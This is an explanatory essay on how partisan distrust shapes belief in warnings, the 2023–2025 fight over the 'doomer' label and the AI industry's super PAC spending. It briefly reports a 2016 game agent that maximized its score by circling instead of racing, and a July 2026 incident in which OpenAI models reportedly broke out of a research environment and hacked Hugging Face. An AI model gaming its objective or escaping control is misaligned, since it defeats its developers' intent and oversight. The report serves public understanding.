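Kahan and colleagues explain this with motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. One person's view of climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can affect that person's friendships. Their examples are an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to being anxious about warming and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax, both of whom risk being shunned. Both may therefore be better off believing what their colleagues believe, and skilled reasoners are better at finding grounds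 for such beliefs. On this view, party matters mostly because political outlook is a decent guide to the values of the people someone has ties with. The Cultural Cognition Project doubts that many people define themselves by ideological groups.

The study's strong result is that scientific ability did not bring the groups together. The study is often cited as proof that intelligence makes people more partisan, but its data don't prove that. As a survey, it did not assign numeracy at random, and numerate people may differ in what they read or whom they know. The correlations are also small. The correlation of −0.12 among hierarchical individualists accounts for less than 2% of the variation in their concern. Kahan and colleagues call their explanation provisional and ask for experiments to test it.

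### A gap without motivated reasoning

Druckman, who had read parts of the 2014 experiment as signs of motivated reasoning, later questioned how much evidence there was for it. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), he and Mary McGrath argued that people who want only to be accurate still have to decide whom to believe. If Democrats and Republicans trust different sources, they will respond differently to the same message. In most studies, their responses would look the same as those of people protecting their party's position.

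An example shows how far apart this can drive two groups. Suppose groups A and B both start out thinking there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. They hear a warning from the same messenger and disagree only about how reliable the messenger is. Group A thinks the messenger warns 80% of the time when a danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not. Group B thinks the rates are 80% and 75%.

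If 20 of 100 such alleged dangers are real, group A expects the messenger to warn about 16 of the 20 real ones and 16 of the 80 false ones. Half of those warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise group A's estimate from 20% to 50%. Group B also expects 16 correct warnings, but 60 false alarms. Only 16 of those 76 warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise group B's estimate from 20% to 21%.

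If a second warning arrives and is independent of the first, both groups repeat the calculation from where they now stand.

| Independent warnings heard | Group A's estimate | Group B's estimate | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 21% | 29 |
| 2 | 80% | 22% | 58 |
| 4 | 98% | 24% | 74 |

Both groups have followed the rules of probability correctly and moved in the same direction, but the gap between them widened with each warning through the fourth. After that it begins to close, because group A's estimate can hardly rise any further. Group B would still need 22 independent warnings before it thought the danger more likely than not, and even more if it suspected that the messengers were copying one another.

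The same arithmetic can explain why agreement between the parties helps. Suppose group B thinks that a politician from its own party rarely raises alarms, warning of 30% of real dangers and 5% of false ones. A single warning from this politician would raise group B's estimate of the probability that a danger is real from 20% to 60%. Merkley and Stecula's cross-party cue may have worked this way, by adding a source that Republicans trusted.

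This account is less able to explain why some people move away from a warning. Group B would lower its estimate only if it thought the messenger warned about false dangers more often than real ones. That belief is unusual, though some people may hold it about politicians, for instance if they think politicians invent crises to justify taxes and keep quiet about the problems they cause. Merkley and Stecula's finding that Democratic cues made Republicans more skeptical therefore fits motivated reasoning somewhat better than simple distrust. The widening gap in the survey by Kahan and colleagues favors neither explanation, since people who score well on science questions may also hear more from the sources they trust.

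Sensible updating can still lead a group to badly wrong conclusions. If the messenger is reliable, group B will ignore a real danger, and if the messenger constantly raises false alarms, group A will panic over nothing. The groups may also have gotten their opinions of the messenger from party leaders.

### How to tell distrust from motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand explain in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* why the usual experiments can't establish whether people judge evidence in ways meant to protect their party. In one common design, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion favors the participant's party. In another, they keep the information the same and vary which party endorses it. Participants usually give higher ratings to the version that favors their party or has its endorsement, and many researchers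 have concluded that they do so to protect the party.

The researchers changed more than whether people wanted the conclusion to be true. An unwelcome conclusion is usually also surprising, because it contradicts what the person already believed. Checking surprising results more carefully is reasonable. Someone whose bathroom scale shows a loss of 40 pounds overnight should suspect the scale. A party endorsement also changes how trustworthy the information seems. As Tappin and colleagues argue, random assignment shows that the new conclusion or label made a difference, but not that motivation was the reason.

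A better experiment would measure trust first. Researchers could ask participants how often they expect a source to warn when a danger is real and when it is not, then calculate how strongly they should believe in the danger after a warning, as in the example of the two groups. If participants believe less than their own answers imply only when the conclusion hurts their party, distrust can't be the whole explanation. However, someone who dislikes a message may already have rated its source as less trustworthy for that reason, in which case the trust measure would hide the partisan motive.

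Researchers can give all participants the same grounds for trusting a source by setting its reliability themselves. For example, they might tell participants that a computer will report whether a political claim is true and that it gives the correct answer 80% of the time. If people who start with the same estimate of how likely the claim is to be true still move further toward welcome answers than unwelcome ones, motivation is the likely cause.

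Experiments can also keep the source and the evidence fixed and vary only the remedy. Whether the government would respond to a danger with a tax or with research grants has no bearing on whether the danger exists. If people are more likely to believe the danger exists when the remedy is grants, solution aversion is a good explanation, though some may also trust a source less once it has proposed a tax.

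Some evidence suggests that the tone of an argument matters too. *The Fairest Test*, a researcher's essay, describes experiments in which each participant read counterarguments built from their own beliefs and concerns. Mild counterarguments made people less certain of deeply held views, and vitriolic ones made their views more extreme. The first result counts against the idea that people always resist unwelcome evidence. The second looks like motivated reasoning, but an insult also gives the reader a reason to distrust the writer.

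These explanations call for different responses. If the problem is mostly distrust, having people the skeptical side respects repeat the tests should help. If people are mostly defending their party or avoiding a remedy, a more trusted messenger will help less, and offering a remedy they can accept may work better. Both processes probably occur, and these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

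### A chatbot accused of bias

A more recent experiment applied a party label to an AI system. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans recruited online in December 2025 and January 2026. All held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

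Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The last group read the third group's warning along with facts chosen to make Sam Altman, who heads ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, look like a supporter of the opposing party. Republicans learned that he had given $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

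Participants who saw the blank screen moved an average of 1.20 points toward the economists' view, on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who read the strongest warning moved 0.86 points, so the warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval, 16% to 40%). With no warning, 34% of participants gave up their original belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest one. The general statement about bias made almost no difference, so people seem to have reacted to the direction of the alleged bias.

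The participants who read the strongest warning wrote more in their conversations and argued back more, according to a second language model that compared the transcripts in pairs, but they were not noticeably more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people work to defend their side. That explanation is less convincing because they also found that the warning had no detectably larger effect on strong partisans, on people who most disliked the other party or on people whose mistaken belief matched their own party's position. These groups should have resisted most if people were defending their party, although the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also had a good reason to question the advice, since they had just been told that the adviser was slanted.

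The experiment bears only indirectly on AI risk. The conversations were about economics, and participants didn't have to judge whether AI is dangerous. The warning was about a chatbot, while most people who warn about AI are researchers, executives, government testers or politicians. Each participant had only one short conversation with one company's model, so the experiment can't show what years of partisan attacks would do. Research on narratives about AI, such as that of Battiston and colleagues, is more directly relevant.

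The result matters more for the credibility of AI companies as political donors. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that growing campaign donations by these companies and their executives draw their products further into party conflict. But their experiment does not show that knowing about a donation makes people trust a chatbot less. The warning about training data alone cut persuasion by 23%, and the difference between that and 28% could easily be due to chance. The strongest warning also combined the donations with photographs and political remarks. An experiment that told people only about the donations, then showed them a safety warning from the company, would come much closer to testing whether the industry's election money makes people doubt its safety warnings.

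## The "doomer" label and the attack on motives, 2023 to 2025

Calling someone a "doomer" invites listeners to discount a warning before hearing it, much as the notice about slanted training data led people to discount ChatGPT. Between 2023 and 2025 the label spread from technology investors to White House officials. People used it to make one claim about AI itself, that forecasts of an AI catastrophe are wrong, and three about the forecasters and their movement: that the forecasters profit from fear, that rich donors fund the movement, and that it belongs to the Democrats.

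### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and later helped fund Leading the Future. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words. He said on a podcast that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023).

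The essay borrows a model from economics. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink was destroying society, and bootleggers liked it because it made them rich. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain if regulation kept out startups and open-source competitors. He argued that the Baptists supply the moral case and the bootleggers get the law they want. His example was bank reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks grew much larger after Congress passed its reform in 2010.

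This argument is about who gains from a law. Andreessen wrote that it holds even when the Baptists are right, so a reader could accept it and still expect a catastrophe. He also wrote that impugning motives is not enough, and went on to discuss the danger. He argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that expecting it to want anything is a category error. He complained that people who warn of extinction can't say what evidence would prove them wrong.

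Andreessen then suggested that inventors who express dread about their own work are claiming credit for its importance, that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that the movement resembles a Californian cult. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, checked one of the links it offered as evidence that institutions pay people to attack AI. The link led to a project by researchers who already worked at Stanford and had found many benefits as well as some dangers. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, accused Andreessen of psychoanalyzing his opponents instead of answering them.

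Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, went further by listing "existential risk" with sustainability, tech ethics and ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for investors) as names for one long campaign against technology. Republican politicians were already attacking ESG, so the list put AI risk among causes that many conservatives disliked, although Andreessen did not present them as Democratic ideas.

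Andreessen also discussed the "Baptists and the Bootleggers of AI Doomerism" in *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, an episode of The Aarthi and Sriram Show. One of the podcast's hosts, Sriram Krishnan, later became a White House adviser on AI.

### The donors behind the fellows

Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. Some members think preventing catastrophes, including one caused by AI, should come first. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in the movement, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism"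 Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had also given the think tank RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity.

At the time, critics mostly worried that the network would help the leading AI companies and distract Washington from existing harms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to comply with it, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. An Open Philanthropy spokesman replied that the Horizon Institute, the nonprofit that ran the fellowship, was a separate organization, and dismissed concerns that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing or placing the fellows.

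People on the left and the right could both make this complaint from the same facts. Naked Capitalism, a finance blog hostile to corporate power, described the network as serving Silicon Valley. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation retold Politico's findings as a story about a "left-wing" billionaire-backed organization.

### Vance in Paris

At an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press. His best-known line, in The Spectator's transcript, is that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future. He also made the bootlegger argument, advising governments to ask whether the public or the company would benefit when a large established company requests safety rules.

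Vance was criticizing European regulators, and he did not deny that AI could be dangerous. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, noted with approval that Vance said he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window". A listener could have taken the speech as a view about priorities that a Democrat worried about economic growth might share.

### The exchange of October 2025

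Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who was then its head of policy, gave a talk at a conference in Berkeley and published the text on October 13, 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared people thinking about AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark argued that with AI, the light reveals a "real and mysterious creature".

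One reason Clark gave was that tests of Anthropic's latest model had found more signs of situational awareness, meaning that the model sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool. Another was that AI systems were starting to write parts of the software that companies use to build later systems. Clark called himself an optimist about the technology and people's ability to control it, but also "deeply afraid". His proposals were mild. He wanted the public to make AI companies share data on jobs and mental health and publish details about systems whose goals differ from what people intend. He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover" for more ambitious measures, which a suspicious reader could take as a plan.

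David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the frustration behind the post had been building for months.

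Clark's essay did not mention state legislation, but Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53, which California's governor had signed two weeks earlier. The law requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, preferred a single federal standard and had supported the state law only because Congress moved slowly. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that modest rules now could prevent a harsher reaction later, like the one that held back nuclear power.

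Bloomberg then suggested that Sacks's criticism had fueled federal scrutiny of Anthropic. Sacks denied it, pointing out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. He said that Anthropic had deliberately portrayed itself "as a foe of the Trump administration" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His claim had some basis, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" and criticized the administration's policy on exporting AI chips. Krishnan also wrote that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allies of the left, and he accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using one state to impose laws on the whole country.

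Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic on October 20 as "one of the good guys". He disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and accused some other labs of disregarding safety, apparently meaning Elon Musk's xAI. Sacks answered that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" and that his endorsement was "all we needed to know". Musk agreed. Hoffman replied that Sacks had not read his post, and offered to talk when Sacks was ready for a professional conversation.

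Sacks also wrote that the "real issue" was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. In under a week, he had gone from accusing the company of seeking a commercial advantage to accusing it of serving the Democrats, which gave Republicans a way to choose a side on SB 53 without knowing anything about the bill.

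Amodei responded on October 21 without naming Sacks. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he listed a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and its hiring of people from both parties. He said Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's main budget bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected 99 to 1. He also quoted Vance's recent remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and said it perfectly captured Anthropic's view.

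### The forecasts themselves

The best case against the forecasts is about AI itself rather than anyone's motives. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Sacks took a similar view in 2025. He said predictions that AI would destroy humanity or replace most workers had proved wrong, and that competing companies were making gradual improvements. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, added that AI still had trouble with simple tasks, but also explained why Clark thought Sacks's conclusion was premature.

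Andreessen's argument that AI has no goals because it isn't alive is weaker. Clark's essay describes a program that he and Amodei wrote about at OpenAI in 2016, which had learned to play a boat-racing game by maximizing its score. It drove its boat in circles through the same high-scoring target, repeatedly set the boat on fire and never finished the race. A program does not have to be alive to pursue something its developers did not intend. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's picture of AI as software under its owners' control. But neither incident came close to threatening human extinction.

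Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis was fair, and AI companies have since partly met it. OpenAI's safety framework defines levels of dangerous capability, and in August 2026 the company said that an unreleased model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under it. Outsiders could in principle check that claim because it concerns a particular ability. The forecast of extinction is harder to test because no one would survive to confirm it.

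### Who gains from the warnings

Warnings could benefit an AI company by leading to rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or by making its products seem more powerful. 404 Media wrote that many of the industry's most vocal critics would agree with Sacks that Clark's warnings are self-serving.

Albergotti concluded from years of covering corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is one journalist's judgment, and sincere people can still be wrong or work for a company that profits from their fears. Liron Shapira, a commentator worried about AI, accepts that Anthropic's employees are concerned but calls the company hypocritical because, by building AI, it makes doing so seem acceptable for anyone.

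SB 53 is poor evidence for the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush startups. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Startups are also among Anthropic's most important customers. But the law could still give Anthropic a less obvious advantage, because a rival that outgrew the exemption would have to comply, and large companies usually find compliance easier.

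By August 2026 Sacks was warning that a federal "DMV for AI" would make new models wait for approval and handicap the United States against China. These objections are about the policy, and their strength doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Kahn answered that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

The idea that fear is good marketing conflicts with another common complaint. That same month, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's negative view of AI, which he said was making business difficult for AI companies. Even if he was right, the warnings could have helped Anthropic relative to its rivals, but critics need evidence for that. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's distrust. He said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

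A financial motive affects how much weight a warning deserves. If Anthropic would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning gives listeners no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the danger.

### A billion dollars from a few donors

In November 2025, Sacks attributed the public's distrust of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she traced much of their money to a few donors, who had given more than $1 billion in total to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was "top down".

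Money has bought the movement an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A single video it paid another creator to collaborate on got 1.6 million views, and its sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million.

Sacks noted that 83% of people in a Chinese poll thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the American figure. But views of the funded material don't show that it changed anyone's mind, and the two countries also differ in economic growth, press freedom and trust in government. A better test would be whether Americans who had seen the material became more worried than similar people who had not. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective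 altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what these donors emphasize.

Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about AI's risks. Adelstein described the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map as more fragmented than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggested. Donors may also shape what the groups on the map believe or just choose groups that already agree with them, a problem Farrell faced with climate funding.

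The accusation about donors is still useful to legislators, because a legislator whose AI adviser is paid by a foundation with a stake in the issue should know that and seek a second opinion. But as Adelstein pointed out, the fact that rich people believe in a risk is not an argument against it.

### A movement of the left

The claim that AI safety is a Democratic cause rests partly on the careers of people who work on it. In March 2026 Sacks wrote that President Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, a prominent figure among effective altruists, told colleagues in 2023 that their analyses informed a coming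 White House order and new export controls.

These ties are real, but a Democrat was president when the field first attracted serious attention in Washington, and anyone trying to influence the government had to work with his staff. Anthropic later sought influence with Republicans too, and its advisory council included former senior Trump officials. Its opposition to the ban on state AI laws isn't evidence that it sides with Democrats, because almost every Republican senator also voted against the ban.

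In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht argues that Sacks targets effective altruists because they are politically safer to attack than Republican populists who worry about jobs and children. Those populists disagree with Sacks at least as much, but attacking them would start a fight inside his own party, where effective altruists have no comparable base. This explanation fits the pattern well, though it is also a guess about motives. Leicht adds that safety advocates had made mistakes and hasty political alliances of their own.

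In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei partly blamed people on his own side of the debate. He criticized "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and argued that sensational voices had dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable.

A speaker's party has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. It would make the speaker less reliable only if the speaker adjusted the warnings to suit the party, and Sacks's posts about Biden's staff and Hoffman's donations offer no evidence that anyone did this.

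### The same argument from the other side

Clark also attacked motives in his essay. He wrote that many people "desperately want to believe" that AI is only a tool, and that some are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public of it. Leading the Future had launched less than two months earlier, so he had some grounds for mentioning money. But other people, including Narayanan and Kapoor, have studied AI and concluded that it is an ordinary tool, and a reader who took Clark's explanation as complete would have no reason to read their essay.

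Other writers turned the charge of regulatory capture back on Sacks. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that he had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. 404 Media argued that Sacks and Musk had found a better way to bend regulation to their advantage, by working for the president and publicly bullying competitors. An official's investments in an industry he helps oversee are a serious matter, arguably more so than a company's open lobbying, because the official has public power. They justify scrutiny of his decisions, but they aren't evidence of whether fifty different state laws would slow AI development or whether AI could escape human control.

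Loose descriptions of political funding can also mislead readers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks, reported the formation of Leading the Future under the headline *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, though the article itself attributes the money to Silicon Valley executives and investors. Readers could easily take "Big Tech" to mean Google or Apple, and those who already distrust these companies may reject the super PAC's arguments without reading them.

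People's beliefs about AI may also have led to their financial interests, instead of the reverse. Andreessen may favor light regulation because he owns stakes in AI startups, or he may have bought the stakes because he already thought the technology was safe. Anthropic's founders may warn about AI because warnings help their company, or they may have founded it because they were already worried. Clark wrote that he and Amodei were "a little frightened" at OpenAI, years before Anthropic existed. His recollection counts for less because he has a stake in the question, but their 2016 post about the boat is still available.

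## The super PAC networks formed from August 2025

Andreessen and Anthropic both funded groups to advance their views of AI during the 2026 campaign. These groups used a method that cryptocurrency companies had tried two years earlier.

### Fairshake's example

Andreessen Horowitz and two crypto companies it has invested in, Coinbase and Ripple Labs, fund the super PAC Fairshake, according to The Intercept (2026). Fairshake's network made more than $133 million in independent expenditures in the 2024 elections. That was a record for an industry-funded group, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026). Fairshake passed money to one affiliate for Democratic races and another for Republican ones, and their advertisements never mentioned crypto. Coinbase also launched an advocacy group, Stand With Crypto, which graded politicians on crypto.

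Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in California and lost the primary to Adam Schiff. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that Fairshake also helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was skeptical of crypto. Both candidates had other disadvantages, since Porter faced a front-runner with far more money and Brown was defending his seat in a state that Trump won by about 11 points.

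But other politicians could take the two defeats as a warning without knowing their cause, as Republicans could after Bob Inglis lost his seat. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the Fairshake model as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending on allies and potential allies in both parties. A legislator with no strong opinion about crypto had little reason to provoke such a group.

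Fairshake and its affiliates still had a large fund after the election. At the end of March 2026 they held $170.4 million, slightly more than the main super PAC for Senate Republicans. In May the Senate Banking Committee approved the Clarity Act, the crypto industry's most important bill. The approval is consistent with the fund deterring opposition, but the industry also had a friendly president and a Republican Senate, so the bill might have advanced anyway.

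### Who runs and funds Leading the Future

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on August 15, 2025, and launched publicly ten days later with more than $100 million pledged. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, was also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake and had worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. The other, Zac Moffatt, had been digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and ran Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients included the Republican National Committee. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the two leaders would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

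Vlasto and Moffatt said that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and keep American workers from benefiting from it. Their group promised to oppose policies that would hold back innovation or help China take the lead in AI. They also wanted a single set of national rules for AI.

The argument about China supports light rules better than it supports a single set of rules, because a strict national law could slow American developers as much as strict state laws could. Supporters of a national law can reply that Congress has to weigh national security and a state legislature doesn't. But OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025, which would not have replaced those laws with national rules. Critics therefore had reason to ask what a national law would contain. Leading the Future says it supports rules to protect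 children and privacy, according to Common Dreams.

A few donors gave almost all the money. The table combines the donors listed in the Campaign Legal Center's complaint (2026) with the dates in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, and counts each gift once.

| Donor | Committee that received the gift | Date | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen Horowitz, half credited to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | August 2025 | $25 million |
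| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | September 2025 | $25 million |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | 2025 | $100,000 |
| Ron Conway, a venture capitalist | Think Big | October 2025 | $500,000 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, a company linked to the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | 2025 | $250,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, divided in the same way | Leading the Future | February 2026 | $25 million |
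| **Total** | | | **$75.85 million** |

Andreessen Horowitz gave about two-thirds of this and the Brockmans gave nearly all the rest. OpenAI itself does not appear among the donors, so calling Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC" is inaccurate, but the company's president is one of the group's largest individual donors. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the AI companies have stressed their independence from the political groups, but also mentions reports that OpenAI's head of global policy helped conceive Leading the Future.

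### One network, two parties

American Mission registered on August 20, 2025, and Think Big on October 15. The mission statements on their websites are almost identical, but American Mission's is about Republican candidates and Think Big's is about Democrats. Leading the Future also funds a state committee, American Mission Florida, which supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

A fourth federal committee, Building the Future, supports candidates who favor data centers. It began advertising in mid-October 2026 and spent $2.51 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The committee had reported no donations as of September 30.

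Citation Needed counted $37.3 million in independent expenditures by the whole network across 50 races, less than a third of what Fairshake's network spent in 2024. The network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. It spent nothing opposing Republicans and $8.2 million opposing Democrats, essentially all of it against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI law. The spending favored Republicans overall, but the support for Democrats shows that electing Republicans was not the network's only goal.

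Most advertisements on both sides of the AI spending fight avoided the subject of AI, following the example of Fairshake, whose ads had avoided cryptocurrency. The Los Angeles Times quoted one that used President Trump's praise for Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and another that praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies.

A voter who sees such an advertisement learns nothing about where either party stands on AI, so AI donors' candidate advertisements are unlikely to have directly taught voters to associate worry about AI with one party. They could still have done so indirectly, by changing what politicians were willing to say. Fossil fuel companies and their allies, by contrast, paid for messages about climate science, so researchers could at least look for the same wording in news stories and speeches.

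Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, does talk about AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it would run advertisements supporting federal rather than state regulation. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, was already a prominent voice on technology policy, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. Leamer has said the industry's message works best when it is about reviving American manufacturing or giving consumers useful tools.

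In May 2026 Wired reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote the American AI industry and present Chinese AI as a threat. The reference site doc.surf puts the price at $5,000 per video. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) said the campaign had sought out left-of-center influencers and accused it of hiding that the videos were advertisements. The Tech Oversight Project opposes large technology companies, so it had a reason to describe the campaign harshly. If the campaign did seek out left-leaning audiences, it was trying to keep support for AI from becoming a Republican position.

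The Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged House Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement, describing the network's donors as Trump's biggest backers in the technology industry. A Democrat who accepted that description could reject the money because of who gave it, without deciding whether a national AI law was a good idea.

### Other industry committees

Meta, which develops AI models, funded separate committees and concentrated on state politics. One committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries, including those for state comptroller and the legislature, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Meta has AI data centers in Texas, where officials disagree about regulating such sites. Until Congress overrides state AI laws, a company with large investments in a state has good reason to care who sits in its legislature.

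Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit, took a more partisan approach. It supports Republicans, shares the Trump White House's preference for light AI regulation, and pledged to spend $100 million on the midterms, according to The Nation. If a group like this became the industry's main political voice, it would send a clearer party cue than Leading the Future does.

### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

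Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future, according to doc.surf. Their network also has two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Anthropic, the network's best-known donor, supports state AI laws like those in New York and California, while OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI.

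Most of the network's money goes first to its nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. On June 30, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organizers attributed the surge to anger at the spending against candidates who favored AI regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

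At that point Anthropic had provided at most a quarter of the money. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that half of the $80 million came from the company. That share probably comes from dividing both of Anthropic's gifts by a total that includes only the first. Adding the July gift to the June total gives more than $100 million, so Anthropic's share was at most about 40%.

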